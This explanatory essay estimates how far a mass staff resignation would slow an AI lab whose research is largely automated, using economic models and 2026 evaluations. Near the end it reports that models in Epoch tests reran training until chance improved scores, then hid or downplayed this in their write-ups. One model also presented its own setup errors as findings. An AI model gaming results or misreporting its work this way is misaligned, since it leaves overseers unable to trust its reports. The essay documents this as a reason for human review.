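# How much a mass resignation would slow an AI lab whose research is largely automated

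## What a lab would lose if most of its staff resigned

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday the 17th. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, reinstated, the board to resign and two independent directors appointed, as Mobile World Live reported. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where Altman and Brockman were to run a new research group. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, according to the letter, which is reproduced in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

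Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) attributes his return to pressure from employees and investors. The employees' threat had force because both sides assumed the company could not survive a mass resignation. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that several employees, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". According to the signatories' account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the board had said that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Neither side seems to have argued that the lab could carry on with its computers and the 23 people who had not signed.

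It is easier to argue now than in 2023 that a lab could carry on without most of its staff. In 2023 the staff of AI labs wrote almost all their code themselves, with occasional short snippets from chatbots. By May 2026 an AI system was writing more than 80% of the code that went into use at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. We can't use the 2023 letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to resign to measure how much difference this makes, because Altman returned before any mass resignation took place and nobody found out how much the lab would have slowed. An estimate for a lab today has to start with what its staff do.

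### How a lab makes a model

Most of the research at a lab consists of finding improvements, testing them on a small scale and building the ones that work into the next model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the independent research group Epoch AI to list everything this involves, divides the work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

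Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Someone must first decide that the idea deserves people and computing power, when other ideas compete for both. People still make this kind of decision. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that its staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its AI agents write. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task of many steps by itself, writing and running code as it goes.)

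The next step is to design the test, which means deciding how large a trial model to train, which data to compare, and what result would count as success. People and agents share this work. Engineers at Anthropic can now give the company's AI system, Claude, a goal and let it choose the method. In one safety project, agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

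Agents write most of the code for the test and do much of the work of running it, including noticing when it goes wrong and getting it going again. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents did well at that kind of monitoring but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. In the six months to mid-2026, more than half of the agents' successes at OpenAI on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Still, some of the help that colleagues used to give each other has already gone. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

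When the results arrive, someone has to judge whether the gain in mathematics is real and whether it will hold in a much larger model. Agents can do the statistics and draft the write-up, but Anthropic lists knowing which results to trust and recognizing dead ends among the few things that people still do better.

If the new data mix passes, it is used to train the real model. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Chips do most of this work, while people and agents watch for faults and people decide whether to scale up or pause. In post-training, the lab makes the raw model useful by training it on worked examples, some from outside experts, and having it practise on problems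 whose answers a computer can check. This two-stage picture is a simplification, and Epoch AI rejected it as a way to sort research tasks, partly because chores such as writing code for experiments occur at every stage.

According to OpenAI, capabilities advance when all these steps go right together, and a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest. Even if agents can do most of the steps, that doesn't show that a lab would keep most of its speed without staff. If nobody chose sensible experiments, agents would spend their time coding and monitoring poor ones. The loss depends on how badly the remaining steps would go without the people who left, which is harder to measure than the share of code that machines wrote.

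### People, AI labour and computing power

AI research has three inputs. Human labour is the working time of researchers, engineers and managers. AI labour is the research work that AI systems do, measured in the human working time it would replace. Research compute is the computing power a lab uses for experiments.

AI labour is easy to overstate. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but this figure counts the hours that agents were running rather than the work they did. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or would never have bothered with, adds much less than a day of AI labour, while one that does three days' work in two hours adds much more.

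Research compute excludes the computing power a lab uses to run its agents and train the final model. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers, because the pace of automated research is hard to estimate without that information. A lab can change this division, since many of the same chips can run either experiments or AI workers. When OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models in August 2026, increased use of chips for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A lab that lost its staff could similarly run more agents if it were willing to run fewer experiments.

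Whether that would help depends on whether agents are substitutes for researchers or complements to them. If agents can do the researchers' work, a lab with enough agents could lose most of its people and hardly slow down. If agents need researchers to direct them, as vans need drivers, buying more agents would achieve very little.

Present evidence suggests that AI agents replace staff on some tasks and make them more important on others. An agent that fixes a bug replaces the engineer who would have fixed it. But when agents write ten times as much code, the engineers who have to review it matter more, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. Computing power can also limit research, since a lab that can test only a hundred ideas gets limited use from ten thousand excellent ones.

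Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would likely slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers today. Their view carries some weight because of who they are. One of them, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, was among the first to resign over Altman's dismissal in 2023. But they make this judgement in passing, to show why a much larger workforce might speed up progress, and it concerns the whole field. A single lab that lost nine-tenths of its people could still read what other labs publish. The same paper also estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. A few thousand human employees would then be a negligible share of the labour supply. The disagreement is over how far labs have already moved from the first situation to the second.

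### What "slower" can mean

People who disagree about how much a mass resignation would slow a lab sometimes mean different kinds of slowdown. One is disruption in the first weeks, when experiments fail and nobody with the authority to restart them is there, and projects stop because the person who understood them has left. Agents could limit some of this damage. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally take a person two or three days. But an engineer first had to assign it the problem and give it access to the computers. A lab that had given its agents standing permission to act would get through the first month better than one that had not, whatever the quality of its research afterwards.

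A lasting fall in research pace would be a separate loss. Research pace here means the lab's monthly rate of AI progress as a percentage of its rate before the resignation. At a pace of 50%, the lab needs two months to make the progress it used to make in one. Counting experiments or lines of code would not measure this fall, because agents might maintain or even increase both after the staff left. OpenAI calls the link between code output and research progress uncertain.

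A rival or a government probably cares most about delay, meaning how many months later the lab reaches a given capability. Delay depends on the other two measures, and also on how long the slow period lasts and how far off the capability was. Suppose a lab is twelve months from a goal when most of its staff resign. If it makes no progress for one month, works at half pace for six while it hires, and then recovers fully, it reaches the goal after sixteen months, four months late. If it never recovers from half pace, it takes twenty-five months and is thirteen months late, though the first half-year looks the same in both cases.

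Outsiders might not notice the loss for some time, because a training run already under way could still finish and the lab could release a model that its former staff had designed. The loss would first show in the product after that.

### Who leaves, and where they go

The size of the loss also depends on who resigns. The OpenAI letter came from staff across the whole company. If only the researchers had left, the people who sold the product, paid the suppliers and handled legal work would have stayed, and money and computing power would have kept coming in. If everyone leaves, research may stop because the company loses its income or its data centre fails, however good the agents are at research. The line between researchers and other staff is blurred, though. OpenAI's own statistics count anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or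 manage projects. The company has also grown to about 4,500 employees, so if 90% left now, about 450 would remain, more than half as many as the entire staff of 2023.

The seniority of the people who resign matters more than their number. New employees at Anthropic typically carry out tasks that someone else has specified. More experienced employees are given a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. Agents have taken over this work starting with the most junior tasks. If the most senior people resigned, the lab would lose the work that agents do worst, and many of the remaining staff would be people whose work agents already do best. If a random 90% resigned, about one in ten would remain at every level, and they could direct a large number of agents.

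Even if resignations were random, they could remove everyone who understands a particular system, because that knowledge is held by small groups. Suppose ten people understand one part of the training system, and each leaves with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten leave is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. For a group of five, it is 59%. So a lab that kept a tenth of its staff could have many systems that no remaining employee understands. Real resignations would probably be worse, since close colleagues tend to decide together.

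Where the staff go hardly affects the lab's own pace at first, but it does affect the lab's lead and the pace of the field. If researchers leave the field, AI development loses their labour, and the lab's rivals gain only the chance to pull ahead. If they join a rival, they bring what they know and speed it up. The lab's lead then shrinks both because the lab is slower and because the rival is faster, and a resignation that slowed the lab a good deal might slow the field very little. Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff was of this second kind, since it would have moved nearly all of them, including the chief scientist, to a single employer with the money and computers to put them back to work.

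## How to calculate the loss of pace from a loss of staff

No leading AI lab has lost nine-tenths of its researchers at once, so any estimate of the slowdown has to come from a model. The model needs a rule for how labour and computing power combine to produce progress, and a way to represent the research tasks that AI systems can't yet do. Researchers published versions of both in 2026. Combining them illustrates the possible slowdown but doesn't forecast it, because most of the inputs are guesses. It also shows which guesses have a large effect on the result.

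Suppose a random 90% of a lab's research staff leave, while its computers and AI systems stay. We want to calculate the lab's research pace after the first weeks of disruption but before it hires anyone.

### Starting with the number of staff

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered a rule of thumb in April 2026. He wanted to know how much faster AI would progress if a new Anthropic model really had made the company's staff four times as productive, the question behind Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His rule is:

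algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI that comes from better methods, not from more computing power. Labour and research compute each equal 1 at the lab's current levels. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of algorithmic progress. Doubling labour alone raises the rate by only 46%.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, so:

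research pace = 2/3 × (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) + 1/3

If staff worked four times as fast, methods would improve 2.14 times as fast and AI as a whole would progress about 1.75 times as fast. Staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

The same rule works for losses. If 90% of the staff leave a lab with no AI labour, its labour falls to 0.1 of the old level. Raising 0.1 to the power 0.55 gives 0.28, so methods improve at 28% of the old rate. Better methods account for two-thirds of the research pace, so they now contribute 0.19. Larger training runs still contribute the other third, which brings the pace to 52% of what it was.

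By this rule, a lab that loses 90% of its people keeps 52% of its pace. One reason is that each remaining researcher has ten times as much computing power for experiments as before. The other is that the lab keeps the whole benefit of ever larger training runs. The rule also implies that a lab with no labour of any kind would still move at 33% of its old pace, which can't be right if nobody is there to run the training. For a lab that could no longer scale up its models, 28% would be a better estimate than 52%.

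Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He thinks a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 would also be somewhat plausible, with the compute exponent adjusted to match. At 0.3 the lab keeps 67% of its pace, and at 0.7 it keeps 47%. An exponent of 0.3 is closer to the view that computing power sets the pace of research.

He also proposed the rule for increases of up to about thirtyfold, and a steep fall could slow research more than the rule implies. If labour and research compute are strong complements, the remaining researchers will soon have more computing power than they can use, and the pace will drop below 52%.

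### Fewer researchers or slower ones

The 52% figure is based on treating the loss of nine people in ten as if the whole staff had stayed but worked ten times slower. Chan and colleagues also group the two together when they warn about a smaller workforce, describing researchers who are "ten times fewer or slower". But losing nine people in ten would probably slow research less than having everyone work ten times slower.

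Greenblatt's labour term is what he calls serial labour acceleration, the factor by which all staff would have to speed up, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. He considers such a speed-up much more useful than hiring more people of the same kind. A company with ten times the staff gets less done than one whose staff think, write and code ten times as fast. By the same logic, cutting the staff to a tenth should reduce output less than slowing everyone to a tenth of their speed.

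Research is hard to divide. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if the lab can split the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. Trammell sees two limits on this in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips the lab has. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves sensibly across promising directions.

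Suppose that multiplying the staff by ten achieves only as much as making the existing staff about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). Losing 90% of the staff would then be like keeping everyone but slowing them to 32% of their former speed. Methods would improve at 53% of the old rate, and research would proceed at 69% of its former pace instead of 52%.

That correction is as large as the one from changing Greenblatt's exponents, but there is less evidence for it. Trammell writes that the value of this parameter has "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

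AI agents do duplicate work. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), several AI workers tried in parallel to improve software that reads XML files, while another AI system, the advisor, assigned their tasks. In one test, the researchers withheld the advisor's instructions from the workers. In one round, all three workers wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of them improved the score. Both repeat runs had similar overlap. So a lab with thirty times as much AI labour as human labour can waste a lot of it if nobody assigns the work. But the advisor was itself an AI system, so a lab that loses its staff doesn't necessarily lose its coordination.

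### Splitting research into tasks

Labs today use AI labour as well as human labour, and the simplest assumption is that the two add together. If AI systems do thirty times as much work as the staff, the lab has 31 units of labour before the resignation and 30.1 after it. Greenblatt's rule then gives a pace of 99% of its earlier level.

Adding human and AI labour together assumes that enough AI labour can replace any person. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the same assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and defines the human-only share as the fraction that AI systems can't yet do to a usable standard. Tasks are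 weighted by the working time they take, so one that takes a person a month counts for far more than one that takes an hour.

The lab needs all its tasks done, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can make up for another. Tasks are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. An elasticity of 1/2 is convenient because it gives a harmonic average, which puts extra weight on the slowest task. For example, a driver who covers half a journey at 30 kilometres an hour and the other half at 90 has a harmonic average speed of 45, while the simple average of the two speeds is 60.

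Let h be the human-only share, H the number of staff and A the amount of AI labour, with H equal to 1 before the resignation. The staff spread themselves over the human-only tasks, so each of those tasks gets H/h units of labour. Each of the others gets A/(1−h). The harmonic average of the two is the lab's effective labour, meaning the combined contribution of people and AI systems after allowing for tasks that only one of them can do:

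effective labour = 1 / (h²/H + (1−h)²/A)

For any other elasticity σ below 1, Tadepalli's general formula is:

effective labour = [h^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−h)^(1/σ) × A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The exception is when the human-only share, h, is below H/(H+A). If people did only the human-only tasks, each of those tasks would then get more labour than each of the others. The lab would do better to move some people to tasks that AI could also do, until every task had the same amount of labour. Effective labour would then be H + A.

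A lab might have thirty times as much AI labour as human labour and a human-only share of 10%. Before the resignation, the human term in the denominator is 0.01 and the AI term is 0.027, so effective labour is 27. After 90% of the staff leave, the human term rises to 0.1 and the AI term stays the same, so effective labour falls to 7.9, or 29% of its earlier level. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then run at 67% of its earlier pace.

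If the human-only share is 1%, the lab starts with 31 units of effective labour and ends with 29.7, and its pace falls to 98% of what it was before the resignation. That slowdown would be hard to detect, although the same resignation slows the first lab by a third.

| Human-only share | Pace after losing 90% of staff, AI labour 3 times staff | Pace after losing 90% of staff, AI labour 30 times staff |
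|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 52% |
| 20% | 74% | 56% |
| 10% | 87% | 67% |
| 5% | 91% | 83% |
| 1% | 91% | 98% |

A mass resignation would slow a lab that has automated half its research almost as much as one that has automated none. Most of the protection from automation comes as the share of research that only humans can do falls from about 20% to a few per cent.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *AI in Research & Development* that science and invention behave like a harmonic average, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1/2. His evidence comes from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who found that the impact of a team's papers and patents is typically close to the harmonic average of its members' individual records, so weaker members count for more than stronger ones. This finding about people in a team may not apply to tasks in a project.

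*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a lower figure, 0.3, for the US economy as a whole. Most studies of how easily machines replace labour put the elasticity below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. They also note that the share of income paid to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, that share should have risen. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI, and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. None of these numbers comes from tasks inside an AI lab, but all are below 1, which suggests that tasks are complements.

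### Why more AI labour can make the loss worse

At a human-only share of 10%, the lab with more AI labour loses more of its pace after the resignation. It keeps 67% of its pace, while the lab with a tenth as much AI labour keeps 87%. This counterintuitive result follows from Amdahl's law.

Gene Amdahl described the law in 1967 for computers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) states it as a hard upper limit: steps that must happen in sequence restrict how much a machine can gain from doing other steps in parallel. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, then:

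total speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Making 40% of the work 90 times faster makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast. Even if that 40% took no time at all, the speedup would be 1.67. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in research. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, AI can speed up science by at most a factor of ten.

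A lab can partly overcome this limit by moving people to the tasks that still need them. Benjamin Jones gives the example of a research field that becomes infinitely productive at half its tasks. If output is the harmonic average of productivity across tasks, it only doubles. But if the researchers who used to do those tasks switch to the other half, output doubles again. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of 1/2, the ceiling on effective labour is H/h², however much AI labour the lab has. With all its staff (H = 1) and a human-only share of 10% (h = 0.1), the ceiling is 100.

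When 90% of the staff leave, the ceiling on effective labour drops from 100 to 10. A lab with three units of AI labour was far below the old ceiling and is still well below the new one, so its effective labour falls only from 4 to 2.7. With 30 units of AI labour it falls from 27 to 7.9, and with 300 units from 79 to 9.7. The lab with 300 units keeps only 54% of its pace, hardly more than a lab with no AI would keep, because people were the only thing it was short of.

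More AI labour makes a lab faster, even though it increases the proportional loss from a resignation. After the resignation, the lab with 30 units of AI labour still has about twice the effective labour that the lab with three units had with its full staff. The proportional loss is the relevant measure of whether a resignation would hold a lab back from its own plans, but a rival will care more about how much research the lab can still do.

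This result assumes that humans do the slow part of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes the limit to the logical structure of discovery, in which each insight builds on the last, rather than to any weakness of AI. If that is right and AI systems can also supply the insights, the sequence will take time whoever works through it, and a resignation won't lengthen it much. The paper also argues that the best team size shrinks as agents improve, because the effort of coordinating more thinkers eventually outweighs what they contribute. A lab that had grown past that size could lose some of its staff without slowing much, though probably not nine in ten.

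### If AI can do the human tasks badly

The calculation so far assumes that AI systems contribute nothing to human-only tasks, which is too strict. An agent that can't choose experiments to a usable standard can still choose them less well, and a lab without researchers would let it try.

Fallback quality is how efficiently AI systems would do the human-only tasks if no person were there, as a fraction of human efficiency. Suppose it is 10%, so ten units of AI labour do as much on these tasks as one unit of human labour. In the lab with 30 units of AI labour and a human-only share of 10%, the best response to the resignation is to move about seven of those units to the human-only tasks. They replace 70% of the original staff's work there, and the remaining people supply another 10%. The other tasks lose a little under a quarter of their AI labour. Effective labour falls from 27 to 21, and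 the research pace is 91% of its level before the resignation, instead of 67%.

A shortcut gives the same answer. Each unit of staff is worth ten units of AI labour on the human-only tasks, so the lab starts with the equivalent of 30 + 10 = 40 units and ends with 30 + 1 = 31, keeping 31/40, or 77.5%, of its effective labour. This calculation leaves out the human-only share because the share stops affecting the proportional loss once it is large enough that the lab would put some AI labour on human-only tasks even with all its staff present. In this lab, that happens at a share of just under 10%.

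Fallback quality matters as much as the human-only share. At a fallback quality of 1%, the same lab keeps 74% of its pace, and at 30% it keeps 97%. If everyone left, a lab with no fallback would have no effective labour, while one with a fallback quality of 10% would keep 75% of its effective labour and 90% of its pace.

The effect of more AI labour also reverses. It makes people more important if only they can do certain tasks, but less important if AI can do those tasks poorly in bulk. With a fallback quality of 10%, the lab with 30 units keeps 91% of its pace and the lab with three units keeps 87%, because the smaller AI workforce has too little labour to spare for work it does so inefficiently.

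The weak point is the assumption that quantity can make up for quality. Tadepalli also makes this assumption for tasks that AI can do, treating a system that does a task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. He admits that this resembles the assumption he criticises in other models, but finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

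Many weak attempts can replace one good one when the task is fixing a bug, since a test can pick out the one attempt in ten that works. But when the task is deciding which research direction deserves a year of computing power, ten poor judgements may be no better than one, particularly if the people who could tell a good plan from a bad one have left. Benjamin Jones similarly points out that 98% is an excellent score on an exam, which adds up correct answers, but a rocket doesn't fly if 2% of its systems fail. The tasks still left to people may be mainly of this kind. If so, their fallback quality, meaning how well agents would do them without the staff who left, could be close to zero even when the agents' plans look respectable.

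### The threshold for a barely noticeable loss

Suppose a lab is "barely dented" if its progress slows by at most 10%. A third of progress comes from larger training runs, which continue, so methods must improve at no less than 85% of the old rate. Under Greenblatt's main exponents, the lab must keep at least 74% of its effective labour to achieve this.

With no fallback, an elasticity of 1/2 and 30 units of AI labour, the lab meets this condition if the human-only share is about 3.5% or less of its research, measured by working time. With three units of AI labour, the limit is about 7%. The limit is quite different at other elasticities.

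| Elasticity between tasks | Highest human-only share, AI labour 3 times staff | Highest human-only share, AI labour 30 times staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 (harmonic average) | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli) | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 13% |

Greenblatt's exponents matter less here than they did for a lab without AI. With 30 units of AI labour and an elasticity of 1/2, the threshold is 5.1% if the labour exponent is 0.3 and 3.1% if it is 0.7. The limit on parallel work has a larger effect. The threshold roughly doubles, to 7.4%, if the remaining tenth of the staff can do about 32% of the original human work because they no longer get in each other's way.

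With 30 units of AI labour, a lab would lose no more than 10% of its pace, whatever its human-only share, if its AI systems did the human tasks at about 8.4% of human efficiency. With three units and a large human-only share, the AI systems would need to reach about 84% of human efficiency to keep the loss that small. A lab with enough AI labour can therefore withstand a mass resignation even if its AI systems do the last few per cent of research poorly, provided that quantity makes up for quality.

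Tadepalli's paper also estimates how quickly the human-only share shrinks as the time horizon grows. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes successfully 50% of the time. From the lengths of 96 tasks set by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At that rate, the human-only share would fall from 10% to 3.5% in slightly more than one doubling. At the pessimistic end of his range, where each doubling automates only about 30%, the same fall would take nearly three doublings.

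That is surprisingly fast, and there are reasons to distrust it. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the time horizon and none that are longer. But a 50% success rate is too low for much research, and some short decisions, such as whether to abandon a project, may be harder to hand over to AI than a week of coding. METR's tasks may also be a poor sample of what a lab's staff do.

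### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, all staff are equally productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the best researchers at up to hundreds of times the productivity of their peers. Suppose a lab has 100 people and no AI labour, and one person does 100 times as much work as each of the others. If 90 people resign and that person stays, the lab keeps 55% of its labour and 81% of its pace. If that person is among the 90, the lab keeps 5% of its labour and 46% of its pace.

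*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment comparing a normal AI company with one that has a fifth as many researchers, much less time and nobody of exceptional ability. It argues that anyone who expects the weaker company to achieve far less should also expect large gains from AI researchers who are faster, better and more numerous, unless there is a reason why the two cases are not symmetrical. A mass resignation can likewise reduce both the number and the quality of a lab's researchers.

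Poor choices also waste computing power. In Greenblatt's rule, a unit of research compute is worth the same whoever decides how to use it. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge experiments compared with human experts, treats research taste as a separate influence on progress, so the same computing power produces more with better taste. If the people who leave have better taste than the agents that replace them, the lab will learn less from its experiments, and the loss of pace will be larger than the task model implies even if the lab runs as many experiments as before.

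The figures also leave out competition for chips, since Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI workers. By Greenblatt's rule, if a lab responded to a resignation by diverting half its research compute to run more agents, its algorithmic progress would fall to 73% of what it would otherwise be, not counting whatever the extra agents added.

People in the model can also switch freely between human-only tasks, but in a real lab, a good data specialist can't immediately take over a training system when everyone who understood it has left. With a harmonic average, output is zero if any essential task gets no labour, however well the lab does everything else. In practice, someone would find a way round the problem, but slowly.

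The calculation gives the loss of pace at a single point in time, and that loss would change. A lab that progresses more slowly gets better AI systems later, so it also waits longer for agents that could replace its staff. But the share of its work that only humans can do should keep shrinking as its models improve, which makes the missing people matter less.

Tadepalli built the task model to study this feedback. With staff and computing power held fixed, AI progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. Whether it does depends on how quickly AI systems take over new tasks and how quickly the work they get from each unit of computing power grows, not on how many people the lab employs. In this model, a mass resignation would delay the acceleration but could not prevent it.

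## The view that a lab would stall without its researchers

In its account of how far it has automated research, Anthropic raises the objection to its own case that people still do the most important part. They choose which problems to work on, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach is a dead end. Without that judgement, Claude would be a capable assistant that couldn't advance AI by itself. OpenAI similarly describes agents doing much of its research work while staff set the priorities. If the objection is right, a lab could automate 95% of its working hours and still depend on the people who do the other 5%.

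### Why direction could matter more than the hours it takes

The task model weights tasks by working time, so it may understate the importance of setting research direction. Choosing an experiment might take an afternoon, but the experiment can occupy thousands of chips for a week.

Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 sizeable experiments a month, and 20 of the experiments its researchers choose lead to an improvement. The researchers then leave, and only five of the experiments that agents choose lead to one. Even though the agents run all 100 correctly, the lab's methods improve at a quarter of the old rate. Under Greenblatt's rule, in which better methods account for two-thirds of progress, the research pace falls to 50% of its earlier level. That is slightly worse than the 52% the rule gives for a lab with no AI labour that loses nine-tenths of its staff.

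More agents wouldn't help this lab, because getting back to 20 improvements a month at the agents' success rate would take 400 experiments and four times the research compute. The success rates are invented, but extra AI labour can't make up for choosing experiments badly when each bad choice also uses compute.

Errors of judgement can also build up within a project. Anthropic describes daily research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. If a project needs ten such decisions and a researcher has a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is 35%. At 80% per decision, it falls to 11%. These figures exaggerate the damage because researchers notice wrong turns and go back, but the lab needs someone who can notice them.

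### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested this kind of decision on its own staff's work. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments at which the researcher went off on a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, won 64% of these comparisons.

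Those researchers had all just made a poor choice, though, and the best model still failed to improve on it in more than a third of cases. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's move was already strong, partly to check whether the judge simply preferred Claude's suggestions. There the models won only about 20% of the time. (That figure is for the models in general, so the best one may have done better.)

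Both results are hard to interpret without a human comparison. A colleague as good as the researcher would also beat most of the detours and lose to most of the strong moves, winning about half the time overall. If researchers went astray at one moment in five, the two figures imply that the model would win 29% of the time overall. If they went astray at half of all moments, it would win 42%. It would win half the time only if they went astray at 68% of moments, a surprisingly high rate for Anthropic's researchers. This calculation treats every moment as either a detour or a strong move, and it ignores how much better one step is than the other.

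So people probably still choose better than the models did in April 2026. Yet a model that makes the better choice three or four times out of ten has some judgement, and a lab that relied on it would be slower and more wasteful but would not stall.

The test covers decisions within an investigation that somebody had already chosen to start. There is less evidence on how well models choose what to investigate, and some of it comes from other fields. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested models on political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Choosing poorly may matter less in AI research, where experiments can answer many questions within days, but the stall view does predict that models would be weaker at choosing questions than at designing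 studies.

### When nobody checks the work

Epoch AI has tested models on whole pieces of work from its own employees' jobs. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

An October round of the test, with earlier models, shows more clearly how they fail. It had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leading models scored 65%. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that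 somebody could act on. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then it presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A researcher reading that result would probably have spotted the mistake. If nobody had read it, the next project might have started from a false finding.

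Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. For the same reason, the score can't be used to estimate fallback quality. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it, and a lab that had lost its staff would have few people to do the revising. However, Epoch's work differs from a lab's, and the models did better at coding and data analysis, which a lab needs in quantity, than at tasks such as graphic design, which it hardly needs.

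Models did worse on a test closer to a lab's own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new post-training technique. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. Sol's method delivered 15% of that improvement after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's delivered none.

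Both models had also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. A lab without such people could have used the chip time, adopted a useless method and believed it had made progress.

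The experiment also suggests that people contribute more than judgement. Newer models were probably trained on the human paper but still couldn't fully match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea. But Epoch tested only one innovation, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

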